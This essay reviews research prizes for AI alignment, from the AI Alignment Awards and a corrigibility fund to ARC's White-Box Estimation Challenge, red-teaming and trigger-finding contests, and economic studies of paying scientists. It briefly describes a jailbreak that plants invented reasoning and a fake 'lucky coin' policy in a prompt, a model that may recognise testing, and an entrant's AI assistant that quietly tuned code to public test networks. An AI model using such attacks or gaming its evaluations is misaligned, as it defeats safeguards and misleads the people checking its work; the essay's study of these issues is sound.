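The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, were mainly for people who had never worked on alignment. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* sets out two questions. The first is how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The second, the shutdown problem, is how to make a powerful system accept being switched off.

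The organisers advertised up to $100,000 but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants wrote 500 words, and Akash, one of the organisers, said that those with promising entries would often write a longer version afterwards. The short format saved people from spending weeks on an idea that the judges would reject at once.

The judges were the alignment researchers Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A commenter objected that the panel would look very strange to machine-learning researchers, since a quick count found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four. Outsiders might conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but could not find one senior researcher to take its ideas seriously. The researcher Sam Bowman agreed that the large sums, subjective criteria and insular panel would look suspicious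 to established scientists, even if the judging was fair.

The organisers replied that few people had thought seriously about these two problems and that they had chosen judges who had. They also said they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. The first critic was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of their own lab would react badly to the panel.

A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, considered the technical side mostly solved. He raised the concern that two of the judges, who he thought believed alignment required a scientific revolution, might dismiss a modest proposal that he would consider sufficient. Appointing more famous judges would not solve this problem. He volunteered to join the panel, and the organisers asked him for more information.

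*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports that the organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes totalling $61,000, plus several honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The largest prize was $16,000, and prize money averaged about $560 per entry.

The judges often awarded prizes for a good grasp of the problem. Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 entry was not particularly promising as a proposal, but that its author understood part of the alignment problem unusually well. He called another winner's idea novel but said it had little technical development. This suited a contest meant to find talented newcomers, but a funder looking for solutions would have received few.

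The easiest result to check was Maximilian Snyder's, which also won $11,000. Snyder considered a system that should pursue its goals without caring whether people switch it off, and showed that two reasonable conditions on its choices conflict:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the system prefers the one with the better average result.
- If one action has a better result than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the system prefers that action.

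An example with invented numbers shows the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Under the first condition, the system prefers A to B and C to D. Under the second, it prefers B to C and D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular, so whichever action it picks, it prefers another. Any solution to the shutdown problem must give up at least one of the two conditions. Readers can confirm this without trusting the panel, but they still need the panel's judgement or their own to decide how much it matters.

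The $16,000 prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved more general theorems about the same difficulty and proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Soares called it "a great start", and Thornley said he intended to keep investigating.

One $6,000 prize went to a team of four that had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. A project of that size probably began for reasons other than the prize. Ethan Perez, one of the four, had advised the project, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

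Sharing credit is harder when the help is informal. A winner of the AI Alignment Prize said that another researcher's comment had prompted his second winning piece, which took him about 13 hours. Some readers wanted the contest to give a smaller prize to anyone who had mentored a winner, but they recognised that dishonest entrants could name a friend as their mentor.

### The Corrigibility Research Fund

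Harms's prizes for existing research began with $27,000 for six researchers and come from a fund that the donor Peter McCluskey helped to start. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises at least $200,000 that year, divided about equally between grants and prizes. It plans $40,000 in prizes for the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December. Harms alone chooses the winners, though Lightcone Infrastructure, which holds the money, has formal approval.

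Researchers do not apply for the prizes. Harms looks for good work on forums and preprint sites and asks people to send him suggestions. This spares researchers the paperwork and the discouragement of losing a contest, but he can miss good work. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, he admits to missing Rubi Hudson's paper *Corrigibility Transformation* when it came out the year before. The paper describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts correction without making the system perform worse. Harms was impressed when he read it and gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant.

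The same work can win more than once, and Harms intends to reward research from earlier years if the fund continues. That would bring the prizes closer to the regular ones he wants. But he warns that the fund may not last, and researchers who remember the AI Alignment Prize have reason to be cautious.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Harms will not pay himself, his family or current employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. The rule excludes colleagues who may know the subject well, and it doesn't solve the more basic problem that one person's opinion decides every award.

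*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms's account of judging the fund's grants, gives some idea of how reliable one expert is. Harms read more than 100 applications and rated about a quarter promising or very promising. He then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to rate 93 of the applications using his written method. Their ratings matched 73% of the time, although he notes that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched his ratings more often. In 13% of cases, they disagreed about whether an application was promising at all, and he accepted Claude's view after looking more closely.

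By his later standards, Harms's first impression was wrong for about one application in eight. The true rate could be higher or lower, because Claude was not an independent judge, as it worked from his method and could see some of his email replies to applicants. Judging finished research may also be easier than judging plans.

Harms publishes his views, which helps researchers see what he values but also shows them how to please him. He therefore treats superficial references to his theory as a warning sign. In two cases, he thought an applicant was trying to flatter him, while Claude took the references as genuine. He also counts it against applicants when their applications are obviously AI-written, and regrets that this may exclude brilliant outsiders who write poorly.

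Some critics argue that public research on corrigibility is harmful because an obedient and very powerful AI system would give enormous power to whoever controls it. In the discussion of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms replied that institutions could restrain the people in control, for example by requiring a large group to agree on each command. He has also set aside prize money for one of the critics, which is an easy way for a single judge to show that researchers need not agree with him to win.

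The prizes are too recent to have led to further work. Two of the eight grantees first contacted Harms after he appeared on a podcast, which is an early hint that publicity draws newcomers to the subject. The grants may help them continue. Harms hopes that within a year several people will think of corrigibility as their own field.

### Winners, losers and people who never entered

ELK paid more than twice as much per entry as the AI Alignment Awards and attracted more entries in less time. Comparing the two contests can't show whether larger prizes attract more people, because ELK also had a narrower question, clearer rules and quicker feedback, and it ran in a different year.

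Winners' later work does not by itself show that a prize had an effect. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize for work on corrigibility. In 2023, he described a new paper on the subject in a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. He was already working on corrigibility when he won, and nothing shows that the prize led to the paper.

Comparing all the winners with all the losers can also mislead. Suppose 20 of a contest's 100 entrants already work on alignment. Whether or not they win, 80% of these 20 will publish more alignment research within a year, compared with 10% of the other 80. If the judges give eight of the ten prizes to the established researchers, on average 66% of the winners will publish more research, compared with 19% of the losers, even though the prizes had no effect.

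A fairer comparison would be between narrow winners and narrow losers, who should be about equally able. An early version of the AI Alignment Awards rules would have made this possible, since judges were to score every entry and pass those with at least 85 points to a second round. A funder could also draw lots among entries that the judges could not separate, then follow the winners and losers for several years. Either method would measure how winning affects an entrant's later work.

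Neither would show how the contest affected people who lost heart or never entered, though it might have changed their plans too. Entrants may also have put aside other alignment work to compete. The online discussions include a few accounts from people who lost heart or never entered, but those who gave up on the field altogether are the least likely to have commented. To learn about them, a funder would have to announce a prize in some research areas and not in others, chosen at random, and compare how much work each area produced. With a handful of areas and a few dozen entries in each, only a very large effect would be detectable.

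## Safety contests decided by a score

Ranking entries by a score spares a contest's organisers most of the judging that the alignment prizes needed, and entrants know in advance how they will be ranked. But the score then has to serve as a proxy for safety. In the contests held so far, it has usually measured only one step towards safety, and entrants have quickly found ways of raising it that the organisers did not want.

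### Estimating a network's output from its weights

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which had run the ELK contest, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts online competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) promised at least $100,000 in prizes, and the organisers later added $50,000.

The contest uses small neural networks with random weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Entrants write a program that reads the weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the network's inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The program may use only a limited amount of computation.

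The obvious approach is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. This is a black-box method because it ignores what happens inside the network, whereas a white-box method uses the weights. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average of its positive part is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation is exact and takes a few multiplications, whereas averaging 10,000 runs would typically leave an error of about 0.03. In deeper layers, the sums no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so a white-box method must approximate how they are spread and how they depend on one another, and its errors build up from layer to layer. Hilton and colleagues' white-box method beat sampling on networks with many neurons per layer, but it broke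 down as the number of layers grew.

This matters for alignment because Hilton and colleagues would eventually like to find out whether there are unusual situations in which a very capable AI system would undermine human control. Running the system on many test inputs may not settle this, because a clever system may recognise that it is being tested. In principle, the question can be expressed as an average. If an output were 1 whenever the system undermined human control and 0 otherwise, its average would be the probability of that happening, and a good white-box method could estimate the probability without first observing an example.

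The contest is still a long way from that. Its networks are untrained, and the Alignment Research Center is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted step by step as training changes the weights. Its researchers argue that trained networks contain all the messiness of random ones plus extra structure, so nobody can analyse a trained network convincingly before they can handle a random one. One sceptic expects the errors in trained networks to have a structure of their own, which would call for different methods. The entries are also not yet accurate enough. One of the better ones in the current round has a typical error of about 0.00015, 150 times a failure rate of one in a million.

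Some entrants would have preferred trained networks. The organisers replied that people could then use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a predictor to the kind of network in the contest, and that a method that actually analysed the network would struggle to beat it. They chose random networks, which are further from safety, partly because a shortcut was less likely to work on them. They also say that if adequate methods for random networks do not exist, they would like to find out soon and give up on the project. They would still learn something from a contest that produced no good solution, though not much if few able people had tried.

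### How the score works

AIcrowd compares each estimate with a reference value from a very large number of runs, and takes the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The entrant 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, gives the current formula for the score, which should be as low as possible:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

C is the number of additions and multiplications an entry uses, and B is the budget. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, its estimate for every neuron in that network counts as zero. In the current round the budget is about 2.2 trillion operations, enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times.

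Under this formula, extra sampling does not improve the score. If one run takes c operations and its result has variance V, then n runs have a mean squared error of V/n and use nc operations. The score is (V/n) × (nc/B) = Vc/B, and n cancels out, so only a better method or a run that takes fewer operations lowers the score. This holds down to a tenth of the budget B, below which using less computation no longer helps.

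The organisers can also generate as many new networks as they like from the same distribution, which few safety tests allow. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner), an entrant points to a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, a sign that somebody had tuned it to the public set. AIcrowd answered that the prizes would depend only on a new run on fresh networks, where such tuning is useless.

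### What the score encouraged

The organisers have already changed the networks twice, mostly because of what the entrants did or were likely to do.

| Round | Network | Prizes | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 layers of 256 neurons | None | The organisers' own method, with learned corrections |
| Phase 1, from June | 32 layers of 256 neurons | $50,000 | Mostly variations of sampling |
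| Phase 2, to 17 October | 16 layers of 1,024 neurons | $100,000 | White-box methods, on the public leaderboard |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the organisers had made the network four times deeper. They hoped the extra depth would favour new kinds of white-box analysis, but entrants instead found better ways to sample. For Phase 2, the organisers made the network wider and shallower to make methods like their own more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

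The change worked in that respect. On the new network, 504aldo measured a score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary sampling and reached 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ with a white-box method, about 220 times better. But Phase 1 was not simply a mistake by the entrants. Hilton and colleagues had said they wanted whichever method performed best, and *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that simple white-box estimates and sampling performed about equally well on networks of the shape used in Phase 1. The census is one participant's summary, written with an AI system's help, and relies largely on entrants' own measurements.

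In Phase 1, at least four teams independently built the same set of 66,048 chosen inputs. One of them then proved that, for an idealised network with infinitely many neurons per layer, no other fixed set of that size or smaller could be more than 0.023% better on the team's measure of error, as long as the average gave no input a negative weight. The result is interpretable in the strongest sense, because anyone can check the proof, but it concerns sampling, the approach that the Alignment Research Center wants to replace. The score drew skilled people to a problem related to the intended one, and they nearly solved it.

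Some improvements had nothing to do with understanding networks. 504aldo's first versions in Phase 2 gained accuracy by tracking more about how neurons depend on one another. The last few used a known shortcut to multiply matrices with fewer operations. They lowered the score by 31%, from 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while the error stayed the same to four digits. The Alignment Research Center, the contest's sponsor, confirmed that the shortcut was allowed. The change was worthwhile for a competitor, but it brought nobody closer to predicting what a trained network would do.

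### Gaming the counter

The score depends on counted operations, so an entrant can cheat by hiding some of them. Hilton and colleagues warned at the outset that entrants could do this, for example by altering a count held in memory. They made entrants responsible for not doing it, even if an AI system had written their code.

jamesrahenry describes one such error in Phase 1. The contest counted the multiplications in certain large calculations but not the additions, which roughly doubled an entrant's budget. The entrant who reported it admitted that their own best public score relied on it. Two other entries led the public leaderboard with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far beyond anything a published technique could explain. Neither remained after the final public rescoring. The best remaining score was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, almost 200 times worse than 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

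In Phase 2, AIcrowd requires every calculation to go through its counter. Entrants may no longer use compiled code or parallel threads, and each program has only 0.4 seconds per network for ordinary bookkeeping. Automated checks and AI-assisted review look for violations, and a person reviews the cases that remain unclear. The organisers can also rule that a file does not count as data. Even in a contest about a mathematical quantity, people have to decide what counts as fair play, and the organisers learned which rules they needed only after the contest had run for some weeks.

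These repairs take time. The June timetable scheduled the final results for 1 October, but in early October AIcrowd was still re-evaluating Phase 1 and had not announced its winners, and Phase 2 was still open. AIcrowd also planned to correct the counter again and rescore the affected entries.

### Paying for the explanation as well

A winning program may be too obscure to teach anyone anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) therefore set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, a fifth of each phase's prizes, for the method that most improves understanding of white-box estimation. The organisers award this money at their discretion. They say they are less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque AI-written code, and they ask entrants to label any explanation the entrants have not checked.

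The organisers will probably read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, which saves time but may miss good ideas. One entrant in the middle of the Phase 1 table tested 54 families of methods by replacing one quantity inside a program with its true value. If the score hardly improved, there was no need to pursue methods that worked by estimating that quantity better. jamesrahenry counts this among the most important work of the contest.

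The ARC Prize, an unrelated contest with a similar name, rewards AI systems that solve visual puzzles, and it has put more weight on explanation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest paid $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the best score. The winning paper described a very small network that solved about 8% of the puzzles in the current set, while the top-scoring entry solved 24%. A panel that read only the leading entries could easily have missed the winning paper.

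Delaney worries that prizes discourage people from sharing early results, and the evidence from the White-Box Estimation Challenge is mixed. 504aldo, who was about tenth of 139 in September and did not expect to win, published the complete program and 25 ideas that had failed. Another entrant soon counted 13 exact copies under other people's names. One person who had copied the program improved the score by about 3.5% by changing a single constant, and reported the change back. But the leaders of Phase 2 had published nothing by then, and 504aldo could only guess at their methods. The method behind the best remaining score in Phase 1 was also unpublished in August. Entrants seem to share most freely when they have little chance of a large prize, so the most valuable ideas stay secret until the contest ends.

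AI systems did much of the work. Hilton and colleagues encouraged this because the contest was partly meant to find out how far AI systems can go on a research problem with a clear measure of success. 504aldo directed the experiments, and Claude wrote the whole program. Another entrant reported editing no code by hand. Using AI makes such contests easier to enter, but it favors people who can pay for a lot of it. It also creates new ways to cheat by accident. One entrant's AI assistant fitted its program to the public test networks until a second AI system noticed.

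### Hidden triggers and jailbreaks

The puzzle by Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel was closer to a safety problem than estimating averages is, because the model contained hidden behaviour. It also suited a prize well, because answers were much easier to check than to find. If a trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible triggers, but testing one takes a single run. Delaney also praises the puzzle for being fun, and thinks safety prizes need interesting problems and well-known supporters to get attention.

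Entrants knew that there was a planted trigger to find. In the case that worries safety researchers, someone testing an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a trigger, and an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer needs to show that a model has no trigger before releasing it, but a prize can't reward that as simply as it can reward finding one. A funder could bring the contest closer to real testing by releasing several models, only some with triggers, and deducting points for false alarms.

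OpenAI's 2025 contest used a real model instead of one with a planted fault. It asked entrants to find flaws in gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, reports that jurors from leading AI companies assessed more than 600 submissions. Durner was one of the entrants who presented their work afterwards, so the account is favourable.

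Durner's favourite entry shows why such a contest still needs jurors. Charles Ye and a colleague added invented reasoning to an ordinary request, including a made-up policy that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. The model treated the text as its own reasoning and gave the information. The pair also trained a classifier on the model's internal signals, which grouped the planted text with the model's own deliberations about policy, and found that the trick worked on another OpenAI model. Anyone with their code can confirm that the attack works, but deciding whether it is more important than another working attack takes judgement. A simple count of successful attacks would have given the same credit to 20 small variations of an old trick.

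A contest like this pays people to find flaws, which a company still has to fix. The contestants act like the breakers in a builder/breaker tournament, and may likewise expose hidden problems. But the number of flaws they find is a poor measure of the model's overall safety, because it depends on how hard they look.

### A target that later models moved

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models did worse. Models generally improve as they grow, and exceptions might reveal a difference between what training teaches and what people want. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Entrants supplied a set of questions, and the organisers tested models of various sizes on them. In one winning task, the model had to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word specified in the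 instructions. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead, which they had memorised.

The organisers offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded 11 prizes of $5,000 each, less than a quarter of the money on offer, and none of the larger prizes. No entry met their standard for a serious and general problem.

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested the 11 tasks on larger models, trained with up to five times as much computation. They report that performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved on one. They suggest that medium-sized models could notice a misleading pattern but not disregard it.

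The prizes were fair because the winners had found real trends. But a trend across existing models does not show what the next model will do, and a funder who wanted to know about lasting dangers had paid for several findings that stopped holding within about a year. Holding back half of each prize until researchers had tested the next generation of models would have paid more for the trends that lasted. This would be a small version of the rolling hindsight prize, with entrants waiting a year or two instead of ten.

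### Separating safety scores from capability

In Ren and colleagues' study, some safety tests followed capability much more closely than others. Scores on MT-Bench and on questions about ethics and truthfulness rose closely with capability, while scores on tests of bias did so much less. Safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge fell as capability rose, because more capable models knew more about weapons.

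Even two measures of the same property can rank models differently. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that model A is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while model B is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy gives each an error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It gives A an error of 0.09 and B an error of 0.24, because it also depends on how often the model is right. A prize for the best Brier score would therefore go to A, while a prize for the smallest calibration gap would end in a tie.

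A funder could also adjust safety scores for capability. Suppose that past models gained 6 points on a safety test for every 10 points on a capability test. An entrant whose model gains 10 points in capability and 8 in safety would then be paid only for the 2 safety points above the expected 6. However, the relationship between past models may not hold for new ones, and an entrant could make a model look safer than expected by letting it do badly on the capability test. Requiring all entrants to start from the same model and keep its capability within a narrow range would avoid the first problem and reduce the second.

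The White-Box Estimation Challenge avoids this problem because its networks have no abilities that could raise the score. Better AI assistants will help entrants win, but the result is a method that anyone can inspect and test for how accurately it estimates the averages.

### How many people take part

The contests count participants in different ways, but the gap between the ARC Prize and most of the alignment contests is too large for that to explain:

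| Contest | Subject | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Awards | Alignment | 118 entries |
| ELK prize | Alignment | 197 proposals |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, Phase 1 | Alignment | At least 147 places on the leaderboard |
| OpenAI red-teaming contest | Safety flaws in one model | More than 600 submissions |
| ARC Prize 2024 | Capability | 1,430 teams, 17,789 entries |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Capability | 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries |

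The ARC Prize offered $25,000 for the best score in 2025, which equalled the first prize in Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge and was half the first prize in Phase 2. The ARC Prize also offered a grand prize, which nobody had won, so the prize money is harder to compare.

Other differences probably matter more. Members of the public can solve the ARC Prize puzzles without training, while entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge need some probability theory to understand the problem. The ARC Prize has also returned each year since 2024, and it runs on Kaggle, a website where many people enter data-science contests. OpenAI's contest, which also ran on Kaggle and concerned a famous company's model, drew several times as many submissions as the other safety contests drew entries. A funder might therefore attract more entrants with a popular host and an accessible problem than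 with a larger prize.

Commercial interest is harder for a safety contest to copy. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on its puzzles, and had heard from several large companies that had started internal efforts. By 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were reporting their results on the puzzles when they released models. A good result helps a company sell its product and a researcher find a job, so the prize money added to rewards the market already offered. Most of the people who worked on random networks, by contrast, had little to gain beyond the contest itself.

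## Experiments and historical studies of paying scientists in other fields

We cannot tell how much research the alignment contests' prizes caused, because nobody knows what the entrants would have done without them. Economists have studied this question more closely in other fields. They can rarely assign scientists to different pay rules at random, so they compare similar scientists whom funders happened to treat differently, or pay volunteers to do a task that resembles research.

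### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support three projects. The reviewers strongly advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that project, and in 2007 it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he had failed to get strong data in time.

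Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether scientists explore more when they are penalized less for failure. They compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist who fails has little chance of renewal. The institute funds people rather than specified projects, usually for five years at a time, and lets them change projects. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years. It dropped about 16% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected only the second decision. These terms resemble the contract that rewards exploration in Manso's model.

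Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH funding. They removed scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

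They estimate that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the 1% most cited by 97%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and their keywords overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work. Exploration should produce more hits and more failures. The increase in failures is harder to explain if the institute simply picked people who were about to succeed.

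The study cannot rule out that explanation, because the institute chose its scientists for their promise and may have recognised people who were ready to try something new. The institute's scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues mention an estimate by Jacob and Lefgren that extra NIH money has little effect on citations. That would suggest the terms of the funding mattered more than the amount, but Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the estimate to such an elite group.

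The appointed scientists pulled ahead only four to five years after their appointment, so an alignment funder who expects the most dangerous systems sooner than that would see little of the benefit before they arrive. The method also needs people who can recognise important work at the later review. The institute asked a panel of eminent outsiders to judge five papers from each scientist, in fields where experts agree on what counts as a breakthrough much more than alignment researchers do. The lenient first review should be easier to copy, since the funder has to wait rather than judge the work.

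### A lemonade stand with a better location

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided the problem of selection by assigning pay schemes at random. Their 379 volunteers, recruited through a laboratory at Harvard Business School, ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, they chose the location, price, colour, and lemon and sugar content, then learned their profit. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so volunteers who moved there usually lost money at first.

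The main comparison covered five pay schemes, in an invented currency worth one cent per franc:

| Pay scheme | Volunteers | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per round | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

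Volunteers who earned a share of all profits mostly refined the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage tried more locations but were less careful, and only 55% kept full notes of what they tried, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of the later profits. The advantage of paying only for later profits is statistically strong. The evidence that a share of all profits is worse than a fixed wage is weaker, because the 20-percentage-point gap could plausibly be due to chance and the two groups' profits did not differ reliably.

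The threat of ending the game removed most of the advantage of delayed rewards, even though volunteers could avoid the threat by following the old recipe. Compensation restored about half of what was lost. The two extra years of funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute serve the same purpose as that compensation. A safety funder could similarly promise a year of salary to any grantee whose project it does not renew.

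The volunteers were not scientists and played for only about an hour, and Ederer and Manso had designed the game so that exploring led to better results. A registered trial, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, is repeating three of the pay schemes with researchers from universities in China and Singapore. It began in March 2025, and its registry entry lists it as ongoing, with an end date of April 2026.

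An alignment funder could copy the first half of the successful contract more easily than the second. Ignoring results in the first half requires no measurement. Rewarding later profits worked because the computer reported them exactly and nobody could fake them. If the later reward depended on a safety benchmark that researchers could game, they might spend the first half exploring ways to game it.

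### Paying scientists to change topic

A reward for alignment research has to attract people who now work on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes in medical research. Besides its ordinary grants, for which scientists propose their own topics, the NIH issues targeted calls for research on a narrow subject, such as therapies for opioid abuse. Each call sets aside about $2 million to $3 million. Myers used software to compare each scientist's earlier papers with each call, then examined who applied. Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, about one in 1,800 led to an application.

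Scientists responded to money, but far more to how close the subject was to their own. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. By comparing the effects of money and familiarity, Myers estimated that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected grant money to move one standard deviation (a measure of how much scientists' moves vary) away from their familiar work.

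Such a move is small. In Myers's example, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need the fourfold increase to work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, though an outsider might describe both projects as the same job.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also asked whether winning a grant changed what scientists researched. NIH panels score applications by scientific field, but the money comes from separate institutes for different diseases, so two equally good applications can have different chances if one institute has less money that year. Using these differences, Myers found that winners published more than losers and moved closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

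These results suggest that a modest alignment prize will mostly attract people whose work is already close to alignment, as the AI Alignment Prize apparently did. This part of the finding doesn't depend on results being easy to verify, because it concerns what scientists choose to work on before anyone judges the results. The size of the effect may be different for alignment research. Switching topics may be easier in machine learning, where researchers can keep using the same software and computers, than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. But a capability researcher may be giving up a job at a leading AI company, whereas the researchers in Myers's data would have competed for ordinary NIH grants if they had ignored a call.

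### What it might cost to redirect a hundred researchers

Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in the direction of their work. At that price, redirecting a hundred researchers would cost about $400 million. The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Moving from capability research to alignment is about as hard as a 30% change of direction in medical research.
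- The funder guarantees the money to each researcher.
- The money pays for research costs, including staff, and is not personal income.
- Everyone costs the same to move.

None of these is likely to be exactly true, and changing them gives very different totals:

| Assumption | Per researcher | For a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million each, guaranteed | $4 million | $400 million |
| Switching costs AI researchers a quarter as much | $1 million | $100 million |
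| The funder counts only the amount above an average NIH award | $2.1 million | $210 million |
| An extra $1 million a year for five years | $5 million | $500 million |
| Researchers must compete, and 47% of them win | $8.5 million per winner | $850 million |

The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has repeated Myers's study with AI researchers. The third row uses the average award in Myers's data, about $1.9 million over its lifetime. A funder who would have spent that much on a researcher's work anyway pays only the remaining $2.1 million for the change of direction.

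The $1 million a year comes from the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). It is the price of a one-standard-deviation move, which Myers measured differently from the 30% change, so the two totals are similar partly by coincidence.

The last row applies to prizes and other competitions. In Myers's model, scientists bear the cost of changing direction when they apply, before they know the result. In his sample, 47% of applications to targeted calls succeeded. At that rate, a funder would have to offer about $8.5 million per award to give each applicant an expected $4 million, so a hundred awards would cost $850 million. The money would also draw about 113 unsuccessful applicants into the subject. If they stayed without funding, the cost per redirected researcher would be $4 million again, but they would more likely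 return to their old work.

The cost could rise further if the change fades after about five years, because a funder who wants a hundred researchers on alignment for ten years may then have to pay a second time. The second payment could be smaller, since each researcher would already have done alignment work. Myers instead takes the fading to mean that a lasting change may require much larger sums from the start. He also points out that no major funder he knows of pays scientists simply to retrain. A grant for six months of learning, with no paper due at the end, might make switching easier for less money than a large project grant.

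The proposal to pay 1,000 capability researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months would cost a quarter as much per person as the $4 million. But that money would be personal income, which is worth more to a researcher than the same amount in laboratory funding.

The $400 million would also buy research. Myers found that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost. An alignment funder could hope for the same, but Myers was studying medical research, where he could measure productivity by publications. A funder that cannot tell good alignment work from bad cannot know whether the people it attracted are more productive or just more expensive.

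Choosing the right people to fund may matter as much as the amount they receive. In 2025 Bertolotti, Myers and Tham surveyed researchers about what they would give up for more research money and other inputs, and used the answers to infer how productive each one expected to be. Productivity varied greatly between researchers. They estimate that dividing current funding better would raise output as much as increasing budgets by about 40%. This estimate relies on researchers' beliefs about themselves and on a model of how they work, and it assumes that a funder could learn what the survey revealed. It still supports using contests to find talented people, which was the main aim of the AI Alignment Awards.

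### Cash for publications

Some countries and universities have paid researchers a cash bonus for each paper in a leading journal. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, compared countries' submissions to the journal *Science* before and after such rewards began. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not with more accepted papers. Countries may have changed their research systems in other ways at the same time, so the study doesn't establish that the bonuses caused the increase in submissions.

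The bonuses did limited damage because the journal's reviewers rejected the extra papers. The funders paid only for accepted papers, and the extra work fell mainly on the editors and reviewers who had to read the rest. A funder of alignment research would usually have to do that work itself, and its judges would make more mistakes.

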